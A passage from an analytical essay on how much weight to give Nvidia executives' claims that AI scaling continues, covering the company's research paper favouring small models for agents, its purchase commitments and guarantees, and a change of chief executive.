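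The researchers pointed out in the paper that small models need little or no splitting across several chips. This particularly threatens Nvidia's sales of the fast connections that let many chips work as one, because a customer who runs only small models has less use for them. Nvidia hopes to earn $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin partly by selling these connections. Small models can also run on phones and laptops that contain no Nvidia chip.

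But there are good reasons to doubt that Nvidia would lose overall. The savings above would be offset if customers used agents 1.6 to 3.1 times as much, and the researchers expected lower costs to speed up adoption. Huang later estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly. Even after the largest of these cuts, it would need roughly 5 to 32 times as much.

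The paper also makes Nvidia's products look good. Its examples of capable small models include Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Hymba, and it recommends Nvidia software for running them. Kress told investors in August 2026 that the company was "great at small models and giant ones", and Huang said on the same call, "So long as models succeed, I'm very happy."

The argument also wasn't quite Nvidia's. According to a footnote, the views are the researchers' own and not necessarily those of any organization they represent. Nvidia executives kept emphasizing something different to investors. Huang said in August that large models were "larger than ever because they're smarter than ever", and gave this as a reason for the growth in demand.

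So the paper deserves only a little of the extra weight that an admission normally gets. To Nvidia's credit, it shows that the company lets its researchers publish an argument that could embarrass its sales staff. Readers don't need to rely on the researchers' motives, because other people can examine the argument. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of technical reports and public benchmarks, also concluded that small models should handle most tasks in agents, with large ones reserved for the hardest cases.

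The researchers questioned whether better large models should lead to higher spending on them, but they didn't concede that scaling has stalled. A large model can keep improving with more computing even if most of an agent's work doesn't require one.

### What would change the weights

If Nvidia sharply cut its supply commitments while its executives still called the scaling laws intact, that would be the clearest sign that their statements are weak evidence. In the first example, the probability that Nvidia would not make commitments this large is 0.26 if scaling continued and 0.44 if it had stalled. Treating a cut the same way would lower a 50 percent prior that scaling continues to 37 percent, and the executives' reassurance would raise it only to about 40 percent.

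Nvidia's total purchase commitments can fall without a real cut in its orders. They will fall by $69 billion this quarter if Nvidia receives what it has ordered and signs nothing new, and they could also fall because memory got cheaper. Investors would have more reason to worry if the $203 billion due in fiscal 2028 shrank before that year began, especially if Nvidia also took a charge for canceled purchases.

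The first payment on a guarantee would matter too. Nvidia said in November that it had not yet paid anything, as ABC Color reported. That is only limited reassurance, because the $105 billion of guarantees for the Ohio campus will not start to take effect until fiscal 2029, so at most about $13 billion of the $118 billion could have cost Nvidia anything so far. A payment during a chip shortage would be a bad sign, because other customers should be eager to take over the space.

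A change of leadership can also test a company's claims, since a new chief executive can blame bad news on the old one. Kress instead raised the growth forecast five days after Huang resigned, and told investors that demand was "far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit. But she had presented the original forecast herself and has been finance chief since 2013, so lowering it would have reflected badly on her too. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reported that the board was considering candidates from outside the company when she took over. An outsider who had no part in signing the contracts, reviewed them and then chose to add more would be considerably more credible.
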